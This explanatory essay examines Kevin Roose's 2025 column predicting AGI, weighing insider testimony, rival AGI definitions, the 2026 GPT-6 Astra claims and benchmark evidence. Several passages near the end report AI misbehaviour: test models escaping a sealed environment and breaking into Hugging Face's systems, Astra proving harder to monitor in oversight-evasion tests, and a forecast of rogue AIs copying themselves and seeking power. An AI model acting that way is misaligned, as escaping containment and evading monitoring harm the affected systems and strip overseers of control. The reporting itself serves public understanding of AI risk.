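# Kevin Roose's 2025 column on why he came to expect AGI soon

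## The column, its forecast and the meaning of AGI

"Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." is a column by the American technology journalist Kevin Roose, published in The New York Times on 14 March 2025. Its web address carries a second title, "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.", after San Francisco slang for sensing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. Roose used AGI to mean a general-purpose system that can handle "almost all cognitive tasks a human can do". He forecast that an AI company would soon claim to have built AGI, and he urged institutions to start preparing at once. He gave three reasons: people inside the AI companies were alarmed, the models kept improving, and preparing too early was a safer mistake than preparing too late. The Oman Observer ran the full text in syndication as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*.

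### How far Roose changed his mind

Roose spent a decade as a technology columnist at the Times, where he and the journalist Casey Newton also started the podcast *Hard Fork*. He has since moved to The Atlantic as a contributing writer. AI is a recurring subject in the earlier work he lists on his website, which includes an early investigation of deepfakes, a book about living alongside automation called *Futureproof*, and a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's chatbot that he says set off a global debate about AI safety.

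In the 2025 column, Roose presented himself as a convert who "used to scoff" at the idea that the clumsy chatbots people use every day might take over the world. But some months before ChatGPT was released, Roose (2022) had already told Times readers in *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting* that AI was in a "golden age of progress" and that they should start taking "its potential and risks seriously". The two columns give nearly the same practical advice.

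By 2025 Roose had gone beyond taking AI's risks seriously and expected something like a match for the human mind by a particular year. This change took time. The technology critic Max Read quoted a remark Roose had made a few months before the column, about how much the mood in San Francisco had shifted and how people at parties had twice in one month asked him, "are you feeling the AGI?" Roose did not say when he had scoffed, and he may well have scoffed at AGI in particular. But he had been urging people to pay attention to AI in general since at least 2022, so his conversion was much less sharp than his phrase suggests.

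### The eight beliefs

The column begins with eight statements that each open with "I believe". They mix predictions, descriptions of 2025 and advice.

Four of Roose's claims describe the world as he saw it at the time. He wrote that AI systems had started to surpass people in several domains, including mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis. Most people and institutions were unprepared even for the systems they already had, he said, and no level of government had a realistic plan. He also wrote that hardened sceptics who call the progress smoke and mirrors were wrong and were giving people "a false sense of security", and that AGI would raise economic, political and technological questions that nobody could yet answer. A reader can check the claim about domains against test results and the one about government against what governments had published. The charge against the sceptics is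 harder to check because it presupposes that the rest of the column is right, and Roose offered no evidence that anyone had relaxed because of what sceptics wrote.

Three more of Roose's claims are forecasts. He expected companies to claim soon that they had built AGI. He expected people to then argue about whether it was "real" AGI, and thought those arguments would mostly not matter. He also expected powerful AI to produce trillions of dollars in value over the following decade and shift political and military power toward the countries that controlled it. The last forecast runs to 2035, so nobody can judge it yet. The second is partly a value judgement, since whether a dispute matters depends on what one wants to settle by it.

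Roose made a single recommendation, that "the right time to start preparing for AGI is now". He thought it might be too early to say whether AGI would be good or bad for humanity, and he did not base his recommendation on either view.

Roose (March 2025) predicted that "one or more AI companies will claim they've created an artificial general intelligence", "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year". The forecast is about what companies will say, so it could come true even if AGI doesn't exist. A company with a product to sell could make the claim at any time. Roose proposed no test that a system would have to pass.

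Roose also mentioned in passing when he expected AGI itself to arrive. Near the end of the column, while arguing for early preparation, he considered the case in which AGI came "a decade later than I expect — in 2036, rather than 2026". So he expected AGI at about the same time as the announcement. But he made that remark in a subordinate clause and gave no probability. His considered forecast, at the top of the column, is about claims of AGI, so it should be judged by whether those claims are made.

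### Three definitions, and an objection to the word

Roose presented his definition of AGI as the usual one, "something like" a system that can do almost all human cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long used another. Its charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its partner and investor, contained a third definition. According to a report by the technology news site The Information, which Read reproduced, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the "capability" to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's board could, at its "reasonable discretion", declare that this had happened.

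A system could easily meet one of these definitions but not the other. If it reasoned about as well as an ordinary office worker on every kind of mental task but needed a person to check each step, it would meet the column's definition. It would not meet the charter's, which requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people rather than equal them. Even a brilliant system that could only operate a computer might fall short of the charter's definition, because much valuable work, such as nursing, building and cooking, is physical.

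A system could also meet some of these definitions and not others. If it beat people at 60% of all paid work but was hopeless at the rest, it would meet the charter's threshold of "most" but not the column's "almost all". A program that only designed drugs but earned its owner $100 billion would pass only the contract's test. And a system that met both the column's definition and the charter's might earn too little to pass the contract's test, if rivals copied it within months and drove the price down to the cost of running it.

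Read thought journalists should stop using the term AGI. He first made the case in his newsletter shortly before Roose's column appeared, in the week that Ezra Klein, another Times columnist, published an interview headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Read wrote that AGI had no universal test and no widely accepted definition that was not circular. He doubted there could be one, since what people count as intelligence is social and cultural and shifts over time. His deeper complaint was that the word makes a long process of development and disruption seem like a single event, leaving the public waiting for "a kind of eschatological product announcement".

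Read repeated the argument a month later, this time with Roose's column in mind, in CJR's *Max Read on What 'AGI Is Coming' Actually Means* (2025). He said people imagine Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch, when AI is already changing business and politics bit by bit. He also pointed to the financial stakes. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at that time let it break with the company once OpenAI's board declared AGI, so journalists who treated AGI as a real threshold were doing a favour to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Read said that none of this required anyone to think AI was weak or useless.

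Roose's column already had a reply to the complaint that AGI has no measurable threshold. He argued that definitions would mostly not matter, because whatever one called it, "we are losing our monopoly on human-level intelligence". This is a fairly good reply, since people can prepare for a flood without an exact definition of one. "Human-level intelligence" has no agreed measure either, so some of the vagueness remains, but Roose also named mathematics, coding and diagnosis, fields where people can count right answers.

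The reply is a much weaker answer to Read's deeper complaint. The sentence in which Roose dismissed the disputes begins with the moment "when AGI is announced", which is the product announcement Read was objecting to.

### The claims of September 2026

The announcement, or something close to it, came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, told a press briefing he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He suggested that people might one day date AGI's arrival to Astra, saying "I think it might be about this model", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

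The press disagreed about whether this was OpenAI's claim or only Brockman's. Franzen attributed it to the company, while Android Authority wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that "OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI". Android Authority's account was more accurate. When asked directly whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler quotes from the news site The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The old arrangement with Microsoft, with its $100 billion, was no longer relevant.

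The company's written material fits that answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the official announcement, opens by calling the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and then gives test scores. The term AGI appears in that opening only in the name of a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the launch post on the company's forum, starts the same way.

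Brockman was also vague about which model had done it. The analyst Ben Thompson interviewed him before the launch and published the conversation the day after it as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). 卜 reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Brockman told Thompson that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, and that in a sense the AGI era had begun. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI承认：为了AGI安全，推迟最新模型*, from the same site, he has also described AGI as a gradual process with no sudden moment of arrival, a view Read shares.

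The president made the claim at a company event, but the company itself did not. Whether this fulfils Roose's forecast depends on how much a personal opinion counts. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay announcing that AGI was already here. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they based this on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If any executive's opinion were enough, that essay would have fulfilled Roose's forecast before he made it.

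Brockman's statement carries more weight than that essay because he was speaking about a model on behalf of the firm that built it, to reporters the firm had invited to hear about it. It seems fair to count the forecast as met in the first of the two years Roose named, though a strict judge could require a signed declaration and wait until the end of 2027 for one.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. He said "AGI has arrived", Revell (2026) reported on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. His statement adds little evidence that Roose's forecast was right. Huang was talking about a model that OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia sells more processors if customers believe him.

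Altman, by contrast, had told a podcast a few days before the launch that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026) in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a blog post that draws on The Guardian's coverage. Yet in July he had told a different podcast that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's model of the time, GPT-5.6, was near the threshold, as 龙 reported for Wallstreetcn in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. If OpenAI's chief executive could describe the threshold as near in July and dismiss the term in September, the threshold doesn't mean much. Siegler drew the cynical conclusion that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI therefore had nothing to lose by using it.

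### Does Astra meet any of the definitions?

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The AGI Society, a research association, pointed this out a week after the launch and tried to supply what was missing. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten varied tasks by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The society found that no test is generally accepted. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

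It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution was still open to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the argument and that Astra had formalised and verified it.

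The result that drew the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The gap comes from how much of its earlier work the model can retain. ARC Prize ran Astra through two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so Astra can reuse earlier work. The best Standard score came at the maximum reasoning effort and cost about $26,000, while the best adapter score came at a lower effort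 setting and cost about $19,000. At medium effort the gap was even wider, with Astra scoring 38.6% on the Standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter.

The news site EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher number. The Standard harness is the better basis for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. But people remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which human players set the baseline. Three months later, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, again only with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

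Even the perfect score would not settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Astra was efficient, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but the games are a small sample of human skills. The AGI Society reports that ARC Prize itself cautions against treating a saturated benchmark as proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the industry's claims, called the system impressive and probably a genuine advance. He wanted to know how robust the ability was, and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a harsher view among independent researchers, that the record scores owed more to heavy optimisation of prompts than to general intelligence.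 That criticism does not fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and attributes the gap between the two scores to memory.

OpenAI's charter definition remains largely untested. EconoTimes found that the company had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark for economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, the nearest substitutes, which cover computer workflows across professions. These scores do not show how a human worker would have done, so they cannot establish that Astra fails the definition, and they are no evidence that it outperforms people at most paid work.

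Under the column's looser definition, experts can disagree about whether the same model is AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of skill are separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were already general even though they were barely articulate. By that reasoning, AGI has existed for several years. Joscha Bach, another researcher from the field's early days, would not use the term for any system that needs the whole internet to learn what it knows. Ben Goertzel, who helped to found the field, says Astra speeds up his own work but has not yet done anything he could not have done himself.

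## The argument from what insiders say

Roose's first reason for changing his mind was the people he had been talking to. Employees and executives of the leading AI companies seemed to him more worried than anyone else about how fast the technology was improving, and he called this the most disorienting thing about the industry. In the Oman Observer text, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The people who build powerful AI have the best information about it, because they work with systems the public has not yet seen.
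2. These people expect enormous change soon, and it worries them.
3. Experts with no stake in the companies expect much the same.
4. So everyone else should take the prospect of AGI within a few years seriously.

Roose asked readers only to take the insiders seriously, not to believe them, and a handful of credible people is enough for that modest conclusion. His own expectation of AGI in about 2026 would need much more support.

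He supported the argument by recalling his coverage of social media in 2010. Nobody inside Twitter, Foursquare or Pinterest was warning then that their apps could cause societal chaos, and Mark Zuckerberg was not testing whether Facebook could help create new bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks on its own. By 2025, AI companies were studying their models for such dangers, and for scheming and deception.

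The contrast rebuts the claim that AI people talk this way because technology people always do. Founders usually promise to change the world without adding that it might go terribly. But the contrast cannot show that the alarm is accurate. By Roose's own account, the public missed the risks of Facebook and Twitter until both were too entrenched to change, and insiders kept quiet throughout. So in the one earlier case he offers, what insiders said was a poor guide to the danger.

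### What each of them said

Altman, the first executive Roose quoted, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". He gave no date for AGI in the essay. The closest he came was a guess that in a decade everyone on earth might be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person could in 2025.

Roose also doesn't sound alarmed, which makes his column a strange choice as evidence that insiders are frightened. He expected life to go on mostly as before in the short run, and he called AGI, "in some sense", just another tool. He did worry that AI might upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and that authoritarian governments might use it for mass surveillance. In response, he leaned towards putting more AI into more people's hands.

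Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Roose in February 2025 that the world was a year or two away from having a very large number of AI systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything". He dislikes the term AGI but accepts the general idea. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that AGI was probably "three to five years away". The previous autumn, he had said it could arrive in as little as ten years.

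Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the year before to work as an independent policy researcher, told Roose that short timelines, meaning that AGI would probably be built this decade, had become "a near-consensus". He was describing opinions about AI, not AI itself, and he did not say whose. Roose placed the remark between a description of San Francisco and the observation that few people outside the Bay Area had heard of AGI, so Brundage presumably meant the people he worked among.

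Roose also wrote that independent experts were "saying similar things". He named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden administration's top AI adviser. He quoted no forecast from any of them, and for Hinton and Bengio he gave readers nothing to check.

### Klein's interview with Buchanan

Buchanan's views were easier to find, because Ezra Klein had interviewed him earlier that month. Klein opened by saying that person after person had been telling him AGI was about to arrive, and he urged listeners who had been telling themselves otherwise to question that. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (Klein, 2025), Klein described AI as perhaps the most transformative technology in history, "landing in a two- to three-year time frame", and complained that the resulting policy conversation was frustrating.

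Buchanan told him that the Biden team had been laying a foundation for something that would not arrive while it was in office, and that the next administration would have to deal with it as a matter of national security and economic strength. He also asked for some intellectual humility, saying that one could extend the lines on a graph and see that AI was coming "pretty soon" without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028.

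Marcus and Klein disagreed about what Buchanan meant by that last answer. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus took it as gentle pushback against Klein's certainty about the date. Klein then wrote to him to suggest that Buchanan had meant he was uncertain about what to do. Klein's reading fits the words better, since Buchanan said he lacked a plan. Still, Buchanan and Klein had different timelines. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade, which could be a year or two later than Klein's time frame.

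Marcus's broader complaint about the interview was that Klein gave hardly any reason to think AGI imminent beyond one good experience with an AI research tool and what people in industry and government had told him. Marcus thought the industry had fooled many officials who were not technical experts. If he is right, an official who repeats the forecast is only passing on what the companies say. But he offered no evidence that anyone had misled Buchanan, and he praised several of Buchanan's points, including one about how safety rules had helped the early railways.

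Marcus also wrote that he and "a great many academics" considered large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, the wrong path to AGI. That is hard to reconcile with a near-consensus, unless the consensus existed only within the industry. A survey of researchers would have helped show whether it did, but Roose did not cite one.

### When the forecasts fall due

Several of these people gave a date, or at least a range. So did Marcus, from the other side.

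| Who, and when | What they expected | When it falls due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2025 | AI systems much smarter than people at almost everything, in a year or two | February 2026 to February 2027 | Early date missed, under three months left |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI, probably in three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | Open |
| Klein, March 2025 | Perhaps the most transformative technology in history, in two to three years | March 2027 to March 2028 | Open |
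| Buchanan, March 2025 | Transformative AI, likely before the end of the decade | End of the decade | Open |
| Brundage, March 2025 (reporting others' view) | AGI, probably this decade | End of the decade | Open |
| Marcus, March 2025 | Almost no chance of AGI in the next two to three years | March 2027 to March 2028 | Open |

In September 2026, Axios reported Brockman's personal view that OpenAI has reached AGI. Most of these rows stay open for now unless the reader accepts that view, in which case Hassabis was too cautious and Marcus was wrong.

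Amodei's forecast is the only one about to expire, and his own later writing counts against it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that if the scaling laws that link computing power to ability hold for "only a year or two longer", the result will probably be what he calls powerful AI, or a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He had also put it a year or two away when he spoke to Roose sixteen months earlier.

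His first forecast put the systems' arrival no later than February 2027, and his second puts it no earlier than June 2027. The two seem to describe roughly the same thing, so if the second is right, the first will be wrong by at least four months. A predicted date that moves back a month for every month that passes gives no information about when the systems will arrive. But this is one slip by one forecaster, and if powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, he will have been wrong by less than a year and a half about something most people in 2025 were not expecting at all.

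The table also gives Roose's date little support. He expected AGI in about 2026, but of the people he cited, only Amodei had named a date that near. The others support the much weaker claim that AGI will arrive "this decade", which is still enough for his conclusion about taking AGI seriously.

### Reasons to discount the witnesses

Roose acknowledged the most obvious objection, that AI executives profit from excitement about AGI and may exaggerate. Marcus asked how else the companies could justify their lavish valuations. Predictions of AGI may also help companies recruit. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review), Heaven (2025) reported that a senior executive at one AI company said AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it were any further off, the executive explained, nobody could recruit people from the trading firm Jane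 Street, and if it were nearly here, there would be no point.

Roose answered by setting aside everyone with a stake. He thought enough credible independent people had short timelines to make the point without the executives. This is the right move, but it means the argument depends entirely on Hinton, Bengio, Buchanan and many unnamed economists, mathematicians and national security officials. Roose quoted the executives' forecasts but not theirs.

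Roose could have cited David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal and former research director at the UK's AI Security Institute. Krueger told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that AGI was maybe five years off. He also believes that superhuman AI is on track to kill everybody and wants the work to stop immediately, so his forecast is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

Read made a different objection shortly before the column appeared. He wrote that insiders had been "whispering stuff like this for years" and that even the smartest people in the industry no longer had much credibility on timelines. His complaint would be stronger if he had listed failed predictions. Heaven's essay in MIT Technology Review gives an example that fits. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed its admirers in the summer of 2025, believers moved the date for AGI rather than conclude that it was out of reach.

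Heaven compared this with a community in the Arizona desert whose members believed they were immortal. Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University, who studied the group and now studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told him that when members died, the rest decided that each death had been a kind of suicide. The comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible person would also move a forecast back after a weak product. AI systems also kept improving while the date moved, whereas the community's members came no closer to immortality.

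A subtler problem is that many of these people got the idea from the same place. Heaven's history in MIT Technology Review traces the connections. Shane Legg suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel as a book title. A few years later, Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AGI for 25 years, is credited with introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first big investors. Thiel and Elon Musk then helped set up OpenAI. Altman posted in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got "many of us interested in AGI". Many engineers at today's companies also grew up reading Yudkowsky online.

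These people believed in AGI before the systems now cited as evidence for it existed. If ten engineers had each examined the models and separately reached the same conclusion, that would be ten pieces of evidence. If all ten read the same website as students and then joined companies founded on its ideas, it is closer to one. The same history weakens the contrast with 2010, because Twitter was not staffed largely by people who had worried about microblogging since they were young. Krueger has nothing to sell, but lives in Berkeley and so may not be independent of this community either.

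A belief's origin does not make it false. Legg remembers an "astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences when DeepMind started in 2010, and Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, told Heaven he used to think AGI was loony. The people who believed in AGI turned out to have a better sense of where AI was going than those who dismissed them. It seems reasonable to count the insiders as fewer independent witnesses than they appear to be, but still give their testimony some weight.

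Heaven was unimpressed by the claim that insiders know more. He wrote that researchers who take AGI for granted talk as if they knew something he did not, but none of them had ever been able to tell him what it was. But insiders do have access to things the public does not, such as the internal OpenAI model that produced the Navier–Stokes argument. Someone who has worked with such a model is well placed to predict the next release, but has much less of an advantage in predicting 2030, because everyone is guessing about methods that nobody has tried yet.

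Some critics focus on Roose himself. Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* proposes that he backs whichever rich and powerful people seem likely to win, first in cryptocurrency and now in AI. That charge concerns his motives and doesn't weaken his evidence.

### The alarm since the column

Roose's heading for this argument was that insiders were alarmed, which is a separate matter from whether they can predict when AGI will arrive. Their alarm has a better record than their predictions about timing.

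Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were already voicing alarm in 2023, when all three signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers for AI Impacts, told MIT Technology Review that the executives warn that the technology will kill everyone, "but they're laughing while they say it".

Their employees have sounded less cheerful. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI, which Burga (2024) covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. The profit motive does not explain why staff would accuse their own employers of concealment, though it explains a chief executive's promise of AGI quite well.

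Both groups were still warning in 2026. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether political and social systems were mature enough to wield it. He also warned against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, which is close to Heaven's complaint.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI for nine years, was blunter. In a September 2026 post, which Torres (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, he wrote that "there are going to be rogue AIs that exist in the world". He expected them to copy themselves and seek money and power, and he thought many people were avoiding this fact for psychological reasons. Achiam is also familiar with the industry's hopes, as Altman had thanked him for reviewing drafts of the optimistic essay that Roose quoted.

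By then, some of the things the companies had been testing for had happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed-off test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios, OpenAI also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline in monitorability serious.

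Autonomous cyberattacks were one of the two dangers in Roose's comparison with Facebook. In 2025 a sceptic could still dismiss the search for them as being done for show. After the break-in at Hugging Face, that view was no longer plausible, whatever one thought about AGI.

The companies are less consistent in acting on their own warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown in model capabilities. He may not mean what he says, or he may mean it but be unwilling to slow down while his rivals carry on. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true, so a warning is more credible when a company gives something up to act on it. OpenAI made a small sacrifice of this kind when it slowed Astra's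 release to add safety tests, after finding that the model might reach the critical threshold.

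## The argument from improving models

Roose found the models' progress "just as persuasive as expert opinion". When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the leading models struggled with basic arithmetic and often hallucinated, or made up facts. By March 2025, he wrote in the Oman Observer text, specialised models were reaching medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils. General-purpose models had become so good at complex problems that researchers needed harder tests. Hallucinations were rarer, and many businesses trusted AI with core, customer-facing work.

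The rest of his evidence was testimony. Ezra Klein had said that Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, was at least as good as the median researcher he had worked with. Roose himself used AI to prepare for interviews, summarise papers and build small apps. Software engineers told him that AI now did most of their coding while they increasingly supervised it. Jared Friedman, a partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, said that one in four startups in its latest batch relied on AI for almost all of their code. He said the founders would have written the product themselves a year earlier, "but now 95% of it is built by an AI".

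Friedman's figures cover only a quarter of the batch, and Y Combinator invests in the companies he was praising. Those companies are also new, so they have no old code to maintain.

This is good evidence that AI had improved since 2022. For AGI to arrive in about 2026, the improvement also had to continue and spread to almost every mental task people do. Whether it would spread depended a lot on what was causing it.

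### Scale and reasoning

Roose named two causes, one of which was scale. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers when it predicts badly. Bigger models, trained on more text with more computing power, tend to predict better.

A 2020 OpenAI paper found that the improvement follows a power law, which means each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the prediction error by the same proportion. If that proportion is 10%, a hundredfold increase cuts the error by 19% and a thousandfold increase by 27%. The gains are predictable, but each one requires ten times as much computing power as the last.

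The other cause was the reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers a problem. Developers train a language model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and so makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to right answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its model o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when stuck. It did better with more of this training and with more time to think about each question, so companies had two new things to scale up.

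Three weeks before the column, Gary Marcus had disputed the first cause, arguing in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that pure scaling had failed. His main example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 but still gave him an account of an earthquake in Montana that had never happened. He expected reasoning to help only with some kinds of problems. He suggested that developers kept showing off results in mathematics and coding because they can generate and verify huge amounts of training data in those fields.

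The failure of pure scaling does little to weaken Roose's argument, since he had already credited reasoning as well as size. The point about verification is more serious, because most of what people do at work has no answer key, and a definition of AGI that covers "almost all cognitive tasks" has to include that work.

### From 9% to 74%

Roose's one worked example came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. GPT-4o, a standard OpenAI model, scored 9% on the 2024 problems (about 1.4 problems), and o1 scored 74% (about 11.1).

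OpenAI's report confirms the o1 figure but gives two for GPT-4o, 12% (1.8 problems) in the main text and 9.3% in an appendix. Roose's number evidently comes from the appendix. The two figures differ by less than half a problem, and on either one, o1 solved over nine more problems than GPT-4o.

OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking time, so the comparison is between a model that reasons at length and one that mostly doesn't. The early version available to the public in September 2024, o1-preview, solved 6.7 problems. OpenAI also raised o1's score to 13.9 by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and picking the best with a separate scoring program.

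The same appendix shows how unevenly the improvement spread. These are average scores for a single attempt at each question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| Hard physics questions (GPQA) | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Hard chemistry questions (GPQA) | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Hard biology questions (GPQA) | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |
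| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 |

GPT-4o's scores left o1 little room to improve in general knowledge but plenty in biology. Even so, o1 gained less than a quarter as much in biology as in physics, probably because long calculation helps more with physics questions than with biology questions, which depend on knowledge. Human graders did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks. o1 also scored only modestly on ARC-AGI, the predecessor of the game benchmark that Astra nearly completed in 2026. ARC Prize, which reported those scores, asked why they were so far below o1's scores in mathematics.

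The jump shows that a new training method can greatly improve a model's performance within months, without a much larger model. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it instantly. That makes the exam nearly ideal for reinforcement learning and a poor sample of human thought. OpenAI cautioned that outscoring people with PhDs on the science questions did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

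### The fridge app and the Deep Research report

Two critics had answered much of Roose's case before he made it. On 2 March 2025, Marcus's *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose* criticized an earlier essay in which Roose, who had never written a line of code, described building apps with AI. One app suggested lunches from a photograph of the fridge. Marcus quickly found a program on the code-sharing site GitHub that did essentially the same thing. He argued that the AI had probably seen this program or something like it in training, so the app could not show whether the AI could build anything new.

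He was right about the app. He also made two forecasts that run until at least 2035. He said that errors in AI-written code would probably persist for decades, especially in novel systems, and that big projects would need human software architects for at least another decade or two.

Max Read focused his criticism on Deep Research. He quoted Klein's full remark about the tool, which is narrower than Roose's summary of it. Klein had asked for one report, on the tension between the American constitution and polarised national parties, and said it was at least the median of what teams he had worked with on that subject could produce in days. Roose presented this as a judgment of the tool's outputs in general.

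Judging even a single report requires care. Read quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought people were mistaking a report's form for its substance and underestimating how hard it is to check the facts in a ten-page paper. The mathematician Daniel Litt had already found what Marcus called massive hallucinations in Deep Research's output. A busy reader will quickly notice that a report is fluent and well organised, but may never discover that a citation is wrong.

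Read nonetheless agreed with Roose that the models were improving. He wrote that AI output had become much more reliable since 2022, and that models that cite sources had made it easier to check. He also thought there was growing evidence that progress in capability was slowing, a view that now looks wrong.

### Timing the programmers

Roose advised anyone who wanted to understand how much AI had improved to "talk to a programmer". While he was writing, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was running an experiment that shows the weakness of this advice.

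*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

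The trial was small and tested people working on code they knew extremely well, and the range of uncertainty ran from 2% to 39% slower. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much better supported lesson than "AI slows down developers". The first lesson is awkward for Roose because he was relying on what developers told him. But his engineers had told him who wrote the code, not how quickly they finished, so they could have been right and still have been working more slowly.

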